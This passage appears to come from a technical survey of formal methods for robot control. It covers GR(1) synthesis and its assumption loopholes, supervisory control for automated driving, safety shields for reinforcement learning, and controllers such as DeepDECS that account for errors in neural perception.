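Contradictory assumptions let the robot win even sooner. Suppose a designer adds the assumption that the door opens for a robot in cell 2, as an automatic door would. If the robot stands there while the door is closed, the environment must both open the door and keep it closed. It has no legal move, so it loses the game. Winning this way can be more dangerous than winning by blocking a door. As *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains, the robot must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its own, so a robot that blocks the door must still avoid collisions. Once the environment has no legal move, the robot no longer has to obey its safety rules, although the real door will still either open or stay closed. Ehlers and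 colleagues prevent this by deleting every robot move that leads to such a state.

A controller can also fail because the model misrepresents how long actions take. *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control* (Raman, Piterman and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that must turn on its camera when it sees a person and must also keep visiting room 2. The synthesised automaton can turn on the camera and move from room 1 to room 2 in a single step. A real robot takes longer to change rooms than to turn on a camera, so it spends some time in room 1 with the camera on, a state that the automaton skipped. If the specification banned filming in room 1, the robot would violate it even though the automaton satisfied it. Raman and colleagues compare several remedies. Some separate fast actions from slow ones, and the most general allows each action to take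 any finite time.

### From capabilities to a specification

In Conner and colleagues' model, each step lasts as long as its action. The supervisor starts one capability, and the next step begins when that capability reports an outcome. If an action hangs, a timeout in the robot's software reports a failure.

The preprocessing stage produces the pipeline's discrete abstraction. A program searches the robot's software for components written for FlexBE, a framework for robot state machines, and combines them with a configuration file that lists each capability's preconditions and effects. It also reduces the many possible results to two, so that "done" and "received" become "completed", while "timeout" and "canceled" become "failure".

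The next stage generates a GR(1) specification for the requested task. The robot chooses which capability to start, the environment chooses the outcome, and the generated rules require exactly one outcome per start. The user adds only the task-specific rules. In one demonstration, a version of the farmer's river-crossing puzzle, these rules forbid leaving the goat alone with the wolf or the corn.

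Failures make it hard to state the goal. If driving can fail, a hostile environment can make it fail every time, and no supervisor can then guarantee a delivery. One solution is to assume that the environment is fair:

$$GF\,(\textit{started} \rightarrow X\,\textit{completed})$$

Here X means "in the next step". The formula is meant to require that repeated attempts eventually succeed, but it is also true in any step where the robot has not started the capability. If the robot has to log each failure before trying again, the logging steps alone satisfy the formula, so the environment can make every attempt fail.

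The natural repair is to give the specification a memory. A flag, *pending*, goes up when the robot starts the capability and comes down only when the capability completes:

$$GF\,(\textit{pending} \rightarrow X\,\textit{completed})$$

This opens a new loophole, because the robot can stop trying after one failure. The flag then stays set, and the capability cannot complete because it is not running. This violates the assumption about the environment, so the robot no longer has to meet its own guarantees.

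The other solution leaves the environment's promises alone and weakens the robot's:

$$GF\,(\textit{goal} \lor \textit{failed attempt})$$

The formula no longer includes a promise about retries that the robot could sabotage, but the guarantee now holds only if failures eventually stop. A robot that suffers one failure an hour forever could satisfy the formula without delivering anything.

### Checking the specification and auditing the strategy

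Before synthesis, the pipeline can test whether a specification is well-separated. Following Maoz and Ringert, it replaces the robot's guarantees with an impossible goal and checks whether the robot can still win, which it could do only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. The corridor specification fails this test because the robot can win by stopping in front of the closed door.

Conner and colleagues treat the result as a warning, which can be harmless, and continue with the synthesis. In a simulation of a household robot bringing bread and butter to a dining table, the test flagged the assumption that the robot never carries two items at once. The test does not take into account the robot's own rules, including the one against picking up a second item. When Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to apply to the next state instead of the current one, this warning disappeared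 in all seven versions they tried, and slugs produced the same strategies as before.

If the specification is realizable, slugs returns a strategy as a finite graph. An auditor then searches the whole graph for dead ends, steps that break the rules about starts and outcomes, and traps, which are loops with no path to the goal. The table shows the results for each way of handling failures.

| Task | Fair environment, no memory | Fair environment, with memory | Failures satisfy the robot's promise |
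|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | working controller | working controller | working controller |
| River crossing | unrealizable | working controller | working controller |
| Household delivery | unrealizable | trap | working controller |
| Household delivery with closed cupboards | unrealizable | trap | working controller |
| Quadcopter flight | working controller | trap | working controller |

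In the household without closed cupboards, all 44 strategies synthesised with the *pending* flag contained traps. In one of them, the robot could keep trying to put down an item for ever, whether or not it succeeded, and never drive again. The flag for driving stayed up, which violated the assumption about the environment. The sizes of the specifications and the synthesis times gave no clear sign of the problem.

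Conner and colleagues also tried adding a guarantee that the robot would keep retrying. The strategy did not change, because when the assumption is broken, the robot does not have to meet the new guarantee either. They suggest making retries a safety rule instead, with an explicit way to give up.

Every strategy with a trap came from a specification that had failed the well-separation test. But the river crossing with memory also failed the test and still produced a usable controller. The test detects loopholes in a specification, while the audit checks whether a particular strategy gets stuck in one.

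Passing the audit means only that some path to the goal remains open from every reachable state. The strategy fixes the robot's choices, so whether the robot takes that path depends on the outcomes it receives. The quadcopter's goal was to finish the mission or end it after a failure, so abandoning the mission and landing also counts as reaching the goal. This goal is also why the fairness assumption worked without memory for the quadcopter.

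### From the strategy to a flying robot

The reduction stage merges two states if the robot does the same thing in both and every outcome leads to the same next state. For the delivery with closed cupboards, this cut the strategy from 46 states to 27. Conner and colleagues prove that the smaller machine responds to every sequence of outcomes with the same actions as the original. The smaller machine omits the *pending* flags, which matter only during synthesis.

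A program then converts the result into a FlexBE state machine, using the list of outcomes from the preprocessing stage. No proof covers this translation. Conner and colleagues tested it by forcing failures in simulation, and then flew a quadcopter called PiHawk through a course of gates more than a dozen times. On several flights, the external position-tracking system briefly dropped out and the flight software abandoned the planned path. Each time they observed this, the supervisor logged the failure and landed the drone. They did not record how many flights each version of the controller made, so the failure rate cannot be calculated.

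Synthesis time varied enormously, even among specifications that used the third formula. The coffee machine and the river crossing took less than a tenth of a second on average. The household delivery took about 7.5 minutes when each capability had its own variable, and 2.5 minutes when a single binary number identified the active capability. After Conner and colleagues added the closed cupboards, the first encoding took more than seven hours and the second about four minutes, though each of these times comes from a single run. The order in which the specification listed its variables also affected the time, and with the binary encoding the slowest order took 99 times as long as the fastest. *Evolution Aware Heuristics for GR 1 Realizability Checking* describes long checking times as a significant barrier to using reactive synthesis outside academia.

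### Supervisory control and automated driving

Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, is an older approach to synthesis. It models a machine as an automaton with two kinds of event. The supervisor can forbid controllable events, such as starting a lane change, but not uncontrollable ones, such as another car braking. The synthesis algorithm removes states from which uncontrollable events could lead to a forbidden state or from which no desired state is reachable. It repeats this until there are no such states left. The result is the least restrictive supervisor, which forbids only what it must and leaves the remaining choices to another program or a person.

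A GR(1) strategy, by contrast, chooses every action. The two approaches also treat progress differently. Supervisory control requires that a desired state always remains reachable, which has the same form as the CTL formula $AG\,EF\,(c = 1)$ for the corridor. Majumdar and colleagues drew on this theory for their remedy, which requires that the environment can always still satisfy the assumptions made about it. But keeping a goal reachable does not force the robot to reach it. In the corridor with the door, a supervisor would let the robot stand in cell 2 for ever, because the robot could always turn back. GR(1) synthesis with the remedy makes the robot turn back and carry on with its task.

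Krook's doctoral thesis, *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2022), applied both approaches to tactical planners, which make a car's decisions for the next seconds or minutes. Krook calculates that a planner would have to drive 255 million miles without an accident before testing alone could show that it was safe enough. Krook and colleagues used supervisory control for a lane-change function and both kinds of synthesis for planners that bring a car to a safe stop. They also used model checking to verify a separate safe-stop supervisor.

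Krook concludes that all three methods can work and that the best choice depends on the application. The main obstacle was foreseeing how several requirements would interact, and the designers of the *pending* flag also failed to foresee such an interaction. Krook also found that arguing that the planner is safe means placing formal requirements on the car's other subsystems and on its surroundings.

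## Shields that restrict a reinforcement learner

A supervisor that only forbids actions can leave the choice among the remaining ones to a reinforcement learner. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the resulting state and receives a number as a reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward.

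An agent has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. A penalty for crashing cannot prevent the first crashes, because the agent discovers the penalty by crashing. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to avoid such harm during training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a trained agent may rate an unsafe action as the best one.

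Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a program called a shield that keeps unsafe actions from reaching the environment. Their pipeline combines a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment into a game, computes the states from which the agent can stay safe, and turns the result into a shield. The agent then learns with the shield in place.

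### A drone, a building and the wind

Könighofer and colleagues explain the method with a drone flying in the wind, and a smaller version of their example shows every stage. The drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 4 from west to east and rows A to D from south to north. A building stands in cell 4D. At each step, the drone flies one cell north or east, but a south-west wind may turn either move into a diagonal one to the north-east. Leaving the grid ends the flight safely.

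The specification is $G\,\neg\textit{crash}$. The abstraction lists the possible results of each action. "North" leads to the cell to the north or north-east, and "east" leads to the cell to the east or north-east. The abstraction leaves out how often the wind blows, how much battery the drone uses and the drone's destination.

In the safety game, the wind is the opponent. As in the corridor example, the algorithm works backwards from the bad state, here the building, and removes every cell from which the wind can force the drone into the building or an already removed cell. It removes cell 3C first, because the building is to its north-east and both actions can end there. It then removes cells 2B and 1A for the same reason. The other twelve cells are the winning states.

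The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are winning states or safe exits from the grid:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| **C** | north, east | north | none | east |
| **B** | north | none | east | north, east |
| **A** | none | east | north, east | north, east |

The shield blocks "east" in 1B, 2C and 3D, and "north" in 2A, 3B and 4C. It blocks the move east from 1B even though the building is still three moves away, because steady wind could then carry the drone into it. The agent doesn't have to learn about the building, and in the six cells with two allowed actions it can learn which route uses less battery.

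Specifications can also refer to the past. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the outflow may be zero. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

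### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. To the agent, this is an environment with fewer actions, so learning algorithms that converge in ordinary Markov decision processes still converge. The algorithm must accept such a list, and several common algorithms have versions that do.

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. If the drone's agent chooses "east" in 1B, the shield sends "north" instead. This works with any agent, including one already trained without the shield, but it complicates learning. The agent can record a penalty for "east", or credit "east" with the reward that "north" earned. Under the second rule, training does not discourage the agent from choosing "east". Under either rule, the final policy may contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to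 stay in place after training.

The choice of replacement action also affects performance. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the agent found the optimal path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that many shields pick a random safe action or a fixed fallback, regardless of later performance. Their shield simulates safe continuations and uses the predictions to choose an action. In their grid worlds, simulating a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path.

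### What the shield guarantees

The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, at any point in training. If the system starts in a winning state and the abstraction covers everything the environment can do, every run satisfies the specification. The proof is by induction. Each winning state has at least one action whose possible results are all winning, and the shield allows only such actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, some environment that fits the abstraction could cause a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

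The drone's safety depends on the condition on the abstraction. If a gust from the west carried the drone from 2C to 3C, the south-west wind could then drive it into the building. The construction counts any event outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, as GR(1) synthesis does with a broken assumption. As published, it treats the game as won from then on, so the shield blocks nothing after the first such event. Könighofer and colleagues say developers need to define a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region.

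Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, the water tank, a simulated car and the submarine game *Seaquest*. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing but did not change the score. Könighofer and colleagues warn, however, that a restrictive shield can hinder exploration, and that visiting unsafe states can help an agent learn its task.

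### Allowing a small risk

The drone's shield treats a gust that comes once a year like one that comes every minute. If every action carries some risk, however small, such a shield allows none of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer et al., 2020) therefore models the environment as a Markov decision process and compares the risks of the available actions.

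For each action α, a model checker computes val(α), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking α. The smallest of these values in a state is optval. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows α if

$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(\alpha) \leq \mathrm{optval}$$

Suppose a robot can wait, turn left or drive on, with risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. At δ = 0.5, multiplying each risk by δ gives 0.010, 0.015 and 0.050. The shield compares these products with the lowest risk, 0.02, so it allows waiting and turning left but blocks driving on. At δ = 1 it allows only waiting, and at δ = 0.1 it allows all three actions.

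Because the threshold is relative, the shield always leaves at least one action, but the risk it accepts depends on the situation. If the three risks were 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the same shield at δ = 0.5 would still allow the first two actions. If waiting carried no risk, any δ above zero would block both other actions, even if their risk were one in a billion.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the agent must collect all the dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned the ghosts' behaviour from smaller mazes and computed risks over the next ten steps. The table covers 300 training games per maze.

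| Maze and ghosts | Time to build the shield (s) | Average score without → with shield | Win rate without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one | 584 | −359.6 → 535.3 | 4% → 84% |
| 17 × 6, two | 1,072 | −195.6 → 253.9 | 4% → 40% |
| 17 × 10, three | 3,681 | −220.8 → −40.5 | 1% → 7% |
| 27 × 25, four | 19,941 | −129.3 → 339.9 | 0% → 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but ghosts still caught the shielded agent in 16 percent of games in the smallest maze and in practically all games in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explain that the shield looks ahead ten steps, which is too few to keep three or four ghosts from encircling the agent. They also loosened the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress.

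In a second experiment, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. It won 16 percent of runs with no shield, 31 percent with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, 59 percent with four crossings shielded and 71 percent with eight. With eight, the other 29 percent of runs ended in a collision, the only other possible outcome. Shielding more crossings made little further difference.

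Könighofer and colleagues use an absolute threshold instead. Their shield allows an action if the agent can still keep the probability of a violation at or below ε over a fixed number of steps. They trained a drone to fly in wind, using a horizon of 20 steps. At ε = 0, the drone took a long detour around a building and got a lower final reward. At 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, learned faster than without a shield and got a higher reward, but it committed more violations than at ε = 0.

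### Why small risks add up

Neither threshold limits the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-step example. In each of the first two steps, the agent can take a safe action or one that causes a disaster with probability 0.1. The third step carries a risk of 0.1 whatever the agent does.

If the agent takes the first risky action and is careful afterwards, its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The lowest possible risk is 0.1. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows the action because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. If the agent survives, the risks at the second step are again 0.19 and 0.1, so the shield allows the risky action again. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The shield calculates the risk at each step as if the agent will be careful from then on,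 and it keeps no record of the risks already taken.

One remedy is to give the agent a risk budget for the whole run. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) developed this approach for known models. Before each step, the agent assigns a budget *v*(*s′*) to every possible next state *s′*. The budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and it is 1 for a disaster. If the current budget is *y*, the shield requires

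$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s') \leq y$$

In the three-step example with a budget of 0.2, the first risky action uses 0.1 of the budget to cover the possible disaster. If the agent survives, the remaining 0.1 becomes a budget of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The second risky action needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. An agent that was careful in the first step still has 0.2 and may take the risk in the second.

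Könighofer and colleagues defend shields without such a memory. They argue that methods that track past risk tend to be cautious and hard to compute, and may block an action because of a danger the agent has already survived.

Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both enforce the limit and allow every safe policy. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both is always fatal. The agent enters only one room per run, so the shield cannot distinguish these policies.

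The budget method avoids the problem because the agent must declare its plan in advance. Before the coin toss, it can assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other, but not 1 to both. Heck and colleagues' shields require no such declaration. They start by allowing only the safest actions and add choices from recorded runs, as long as the worst policy they allow stays within the limit. Building a permissive shield this way can require many recorded choices.

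### Learned models, limited sensors and continuous states

All these calculations require known probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from samples and calculate an interval for each one. Their shield keeps to the risk limit even under the worst probabilities within the intervals. The guarantee therefore holds for the real environment with the confidence of the intervals, which was 95 percent in their experiments.

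In experiments with small to moderate samples, a shield that treated the estimates as exact often missed the required level of safety, while the robust shields met it. However, the robust shields led to a lower reward when data were scarce, and in one *Pac-Man* variant the smallest samples were not enough to build one. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence for low failure rates than the experiment is.

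Data alone cannot show that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. *ProSh* (2025) learns to estimate risk directly, without a model, but its guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

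When sensors are limited, the shield may be unable to determine which state the system is in, so an action counts as safe only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the safety requirement into parts and build a shield from them. Their agent remained safe in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

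For continuous states, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) places a lattice over the state space and computes safe actions from data. It uses one set of data to enlarge the safe region and another to certify it. Fulton and Platzer instead used a theorem prover to derive the restrictions from a model of continuous physics.

### Does a shield need the model that learning was meant to avoid?

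A shield requires a model of the environment, but engineers often use reinforcement learning because they lack a good one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the environment, deciding which actions to block requires some knowledge of that environment.

They reply that the model only has to cover what matters for safety. The water-tank shield contains nothing about energy use, which the agent has to learn. The car's shield only needs data on which side of the car is close to a wall. In *Pac-Man*, ignoring the dots reduced one model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².

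The reply is convincing where danger depends on a few simple quantities, but weaker where the physics that makes a task hard to model also makes it dangerous. Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy* that an analytic model of a robot is often impossible to derive, for example when the robot handles objects with a lot of physical contact. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically, but from grid environments that are themselves computer programs.

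Even with a good model, a shield needs correct inputs. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only images of the screen, while the shield took the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real vehicle must get this kind of information from its sensors, and a shield cannot block a collision with an obstacle that the vision system has missed.

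## Controllers that account for neural perception errors: DeepDECS

The methods described so far mostly assume that the controller knows the current state. In many robots, a neural network determines the state by classifying camera images or other sensor readings, and some of its classifications are wrong. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present DeepDECS, a pipeline that takes a trained network and, without changing it, designs a controller that accounts for its errors. It measures how often the network errs, adds the error rates to a Markov model of the robot, and searches for controllers that meet the requirements in that model.

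Their running example is a robot that drives from waypoint to waypoint and may meet another moving agent. The network receives the agent's relative position, speed, heading and rate of turn, and predicts whether driving on would lead to a collision. The controller then either drives or waits briefly and looks again. Collisions in this example are costly but not catastrophic, so the PCTL requirement allows some:

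$$P_{\geq 0.9}\,[\,\neg\textit{collision}\ U\ \textit{done}\,]$$

Among the controllers that satisfy it, Calinescu and colleagues look for the best trade-offs between avoiding collisions and saving time.

### Measuring the errors

DeepDECS applies one or more checks to each prediction to assess how much to trust it. The confidence check passes if the network gives its answer a probability of at least 0.8, after a calibration step that corrects the network's usually unreliable confidence values. The robustness check passes if no change to the input within a distance of 0.05 would change the answer. Both checks can also run while the robot is driving, because they don't need the true answer. Passing them doesn't prove that a prediction is right, since a network can be confidently wrong about an input and everything near it.

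DeepDECS runs the network on labelled test data and counts its errors separately for predictions that pass a check and those that fail it. The table shows the counts for the confidence check on 49,000 test inputs, with each count's share of the inputs from the same true situation in brackets.

| True situation | Check | Predicted collision | Predicted clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | passed | 2,302 (0.41) | 180 (0.03) |
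| On a collision course | failed | 2,786 (0.50) | 353 (0.06) |
| Clear | passed | 1,266 (0.03) | 25,095 (0.58) |
| Clear | failed | 8,447 (0.19) | 8,571 (0.20) |

When the way is clear, the network is right 95 percent of the time if the check passes, but only 50 percent if the check fails.

For a true situation *k*, a predicted situation *k′* and a check result *v*, the model needs the probability

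$$p(k', v \mid k) = \frac{\text{inputs in situation } k \text{ with prediction } k' \text{ and result } v}{\text{all inputs in situation } k}$$

The bracketed shares follow this formula. The paper's worked example instead divides by the total of a single table row, which gives 0.93 rather than 0.41 for the first entry. The example's values cannot be the transition probabilities, because they add up to 2 for each true situation.

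### Inserting the errors into the model

An engineer first writes a Markov model of a robot with perfect perception. In this model, another agent is nearby at each waypoint with probability 0.8, and a nearby agent is on a collision course with probability 0.25. A tool then adds the network's prediction and the check result to each state and multiplies the probabilities. When an agent is on a collision course, the network predicts a clear path and the check passes with probability 0.03. The probability that a nearby agent is on a collision course and both of these errors occur is therefore 0.25 × 0.03, or about 0.008.

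The true situation stays in the model so that the model checker can count collisions, but the controller's choice may depend only on the prediction, the check result and what the robot knows about itself. If $x_{k',v}$ is the probability that the controller waits after prediction *k′* and check result *v*, then in true situation *k* it waits with probability

$$x_k = \sum_{k',v} p(k', v \mid k)\; x_{k',v}$$

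For example, a controller that drives only when the network predicts a clear path and the check passes will wait with probability 0.97 on a collision course and 0.42 when the way is clear. A robot with perfect perception could imitate it by waiting at random with these probabilities. Calinescu and colleagues use this imitation to prove that if no controller with perfect perception can meet a requirement, no controller that relies on the network can either.

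### Choosing a controller

With one check, the robot's controller consists of four waiting probabilities, one for each combination of prediction and check result. Calinescu and colleagues varied each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and evaluated the resulting 14,641 controllers with the model checker PRISM. They discarded those that missed the requirement and kept the Pareto-optimal ones. A controller is Pareto optimal if no other controller improves on it in one objective without being worse in another.

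The error rates above show what the check contributes. In the model, a drive takes 9.95 seconds, each wait adds 5 and a collision adds 2.57. If leaving an empty waypoint always counts as safe, the results for one drive are:

| Controller | Probability of no collision | Expected time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect perception, waits only on a collision course | 100% | 11.2 |
| Drives whenever the network predicts a clear path | 97.2% | 12.3 |
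| Drives only if the path is predicted clear and the check passes | 98.8% | 14.0 |
| Ignores the check but waits at random to reach the same safety | 98.8% | 22.6 |

Without the check, a robot can reach 98.8 percent only by waiting about five out of every six times the network predicts a clear path, whereas with the check it waits mainly when the prediction is unreliable.

The model printed in the paper does not treat empty waypoints as safe. It starts with the label "on a collision course" and updates it only when another agent is nearby, so a robot that finds nobody at its first look, which happens with probability 0.2, counts as having collided. No controller could then have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a collision, yet the paper reports many that do, so the code probably differs from the printed model.

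The model also covers only one drive between neighbouring waypoints, although Calinescu and colleagues state the requirement for the whole journey. If the chance of avoiding a collision is 98.8 percent on each drive, it falls to about 89 percent over ten drives.

### Results in simulation

In the second case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using data such as eye movements, heart rate and the car's position. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and vibrating alerts. Over a 45-minute trip, it must make the expected risk and nuisance scores as low as possible, with risk at or below 100 and nuisance at or below 6,000.

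There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so Calinescu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. The search ran for five hours on five processors. It may miss the best controllers, but PRISM evaluates every candidate against the requirements.

An earlier version of the work, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), gives the average distance between the best trade-offs with perfect perception and those with the neural network. Smaller distances are better, and the two columns use different scales.

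| Checks used | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300.16 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48.35 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 77.85 |
| Both | 0.11 | 40.78 |

The first check brings most of the benefit. The checks took between 0.2 and 110.2 milliseconds per prediction, which is fast enough for either task. Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers assuming that the network is always right, and the controllers' actual results differed considerably from the predicted ones.

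Adding a check provably never makes the best available controller worse, because a controller can always ignore the result. Even a check that is always wrong would help, since the controller could reverse its result. However, the proof assumes exact probabilities. Each added check doubles the number of error tables, leaving fewer test inputs for each table, so the estimated probabilities become less reliable.

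### When conditions change

PRISM calculates the probability of a collision in the model, but the model's error rates come from test data. For the robot, the earlier version reports simulated journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints, with 100 journeys of each length. The measured averages came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. The same simulator had also produced the test data, so the experiment supports the calculation but doesn't show that the error rates would hold outside that simulator.

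Calinescu and colleagues say the guarantee covers only the conditions that the test data represent. They give the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape.

Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, calculate the effect of such a change for a similar robot. In their example, the share of collision courses the network misses rises from 5 to 92 percent under new conditions. With the controller unchanged, the reported probability of avoiding a collision falls from 93.5 to 78.8 percent, below the required 90. Both probabilities match those from a model that keeps an outdated collision label after the other agent has gone, much like the model printed for DeepDECS. Without this fault, the same error rates give 98.7 and 79.1 percent, so the true loss of safety is larger than reported.

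To address this, Fan and Lin monitor the network's accuracy over the latest 1,000 inputs. If it drops below 90 percent, a second copy of the software retrains the network, measures its errors again and computes a new controller, while the first copy keeps driving. They tested this with a network trained on a narrow range of inputs and then exposed to the full range. Average safety was 90.5 percent with repairs. Without them, it was 78.6 percent, lower than the 81.2 percent achieved by random guessing.

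The remedy works only if the robot can find out afterwards whether its predictions were right. The robot also keeps using the old controller until the monitor has collected enough errors and the repair is complete, so an average above 90 percent can include periods of much lower safety.

### Intervals instead of single rates

Small samples make estimated error rates unreliable even when conditions stay the same. If a network makes no mistakes on 20 test inputs, its estimated error rate is zero, but an exact 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 17 percent. In the robot's error table, the 180 missed collision courses that passed the check give a narrower interval, from about 2.8 to 3.7 percent.

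Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, put such intervals directly into the model and assume the worst rates within them, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do for their robust shields. The resulting guarantee has two levels:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\,\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \geq 1-\beta\,\big] \geq 1-\alpha$$

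The outer probability is the confidence that the intervals contain the true rates, and the inner one is the chance that a run is safe if they do. The resulting guarantee is cautious. In one experiment, a simulated agent reached its target in every test run, but the guaranteed probability was only 58 percent.

For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect fresh data and estimate the probability that the new error rates still lie within the old intervals. The probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 when the environment had not changed. In ten environments with a strong bias in the sensor readings, it fell to 0, and the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent. The experiment left out weaker biases because the team could not clearly classify those environments as changed or unchanged. The reported probability is the median over all states, so it could stay high if the network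 became unreliable in only a few dangerous states.

Another difficulty is that error rates can vary within a single state of the model. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) points out that an earlier interval method ignores the mismatch between discrete models and continuous sensing. A network may recognise a nearby agent much more reliably than a distant one, even if the model puts both in the same class. A new controller can then change the average error rate by changing how often the robot meets nearby and distant agents.

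### Using the history of observations

DeepDECS controllers react only to the latest prediction. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that uses the whole history. The shield tracks a range of probabilities for each state and allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least β throughout that range. Mangal also helped develop DeepDECS.

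Suppose the probability that a path is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then predicts "clear", which it does with probability 0.7 to 0.9 on a clear path and 0.2 to 0.4 on a blocked one. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability that the path is clear is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

and the highest is about 0.87. If driving is safe only on a clear path, the shield allows it at β = 0.5 but blocks it at β = 0.6.

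The guarantee weakens quickly over time. If every step is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. In a simulated aircraft-taxiing task of 20 steps, 25.5 percent of runs with the interval shield failed, compared with 35.5 percent for a shield that used single estimated rates. But the interval shield got stuck more often, blocking every action at some point in 21.5 percent of runs, compared with 15.5 percent for the other shield. In a grid with obstacles, it reduced failures from 16 to 6 percent but raised the share of stuck runs from 52 to 80 percent. It was too slow for the two largest of the four test systems, which had 82 and 344 states.

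### Errors that persist

DeepDECS assumes that, given the true situation, the network's errors are independent from one observation to the next. Successive camera images are often too similar for this assumption to hold. For example, a robot might drive only after two "clear" predictions in a row, while another agent stays on a collision course throughout. The network in the error table misses 9.5 percent of collision courses, so under this assumption, the probability of missing this one twice is 0.095², or about 0.009. If the same glare hides the agent in both images, the probability stays close to 0.095, about ten times as high.

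The driver-alert system has a similar problem. Its model samples a new error every four seconds, but a network that misreads one driver's eye movements may do so for the whole trip. The expected risk could then be acceptable on average across drivers but far too high for that driver.

Scarbro and Mangal allow the error rates to vary from step to step, but only within confidence intervals. These intervals do not account for strongly dependent errors. If one error makes the next almost certain, the error rate after a mistake is close to 1, far outside any interval narrow enough to be useful.

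*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by estimating a separate error model for each environmental condition. If fog lasts for a whole run, such a model can use the higher error rate at every step. To capture errors that persist within one condition, engineers would also need to test the network on image sequences and measure how often one mistake follows another.

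## From a proved physical model to machine code: VeriPhy

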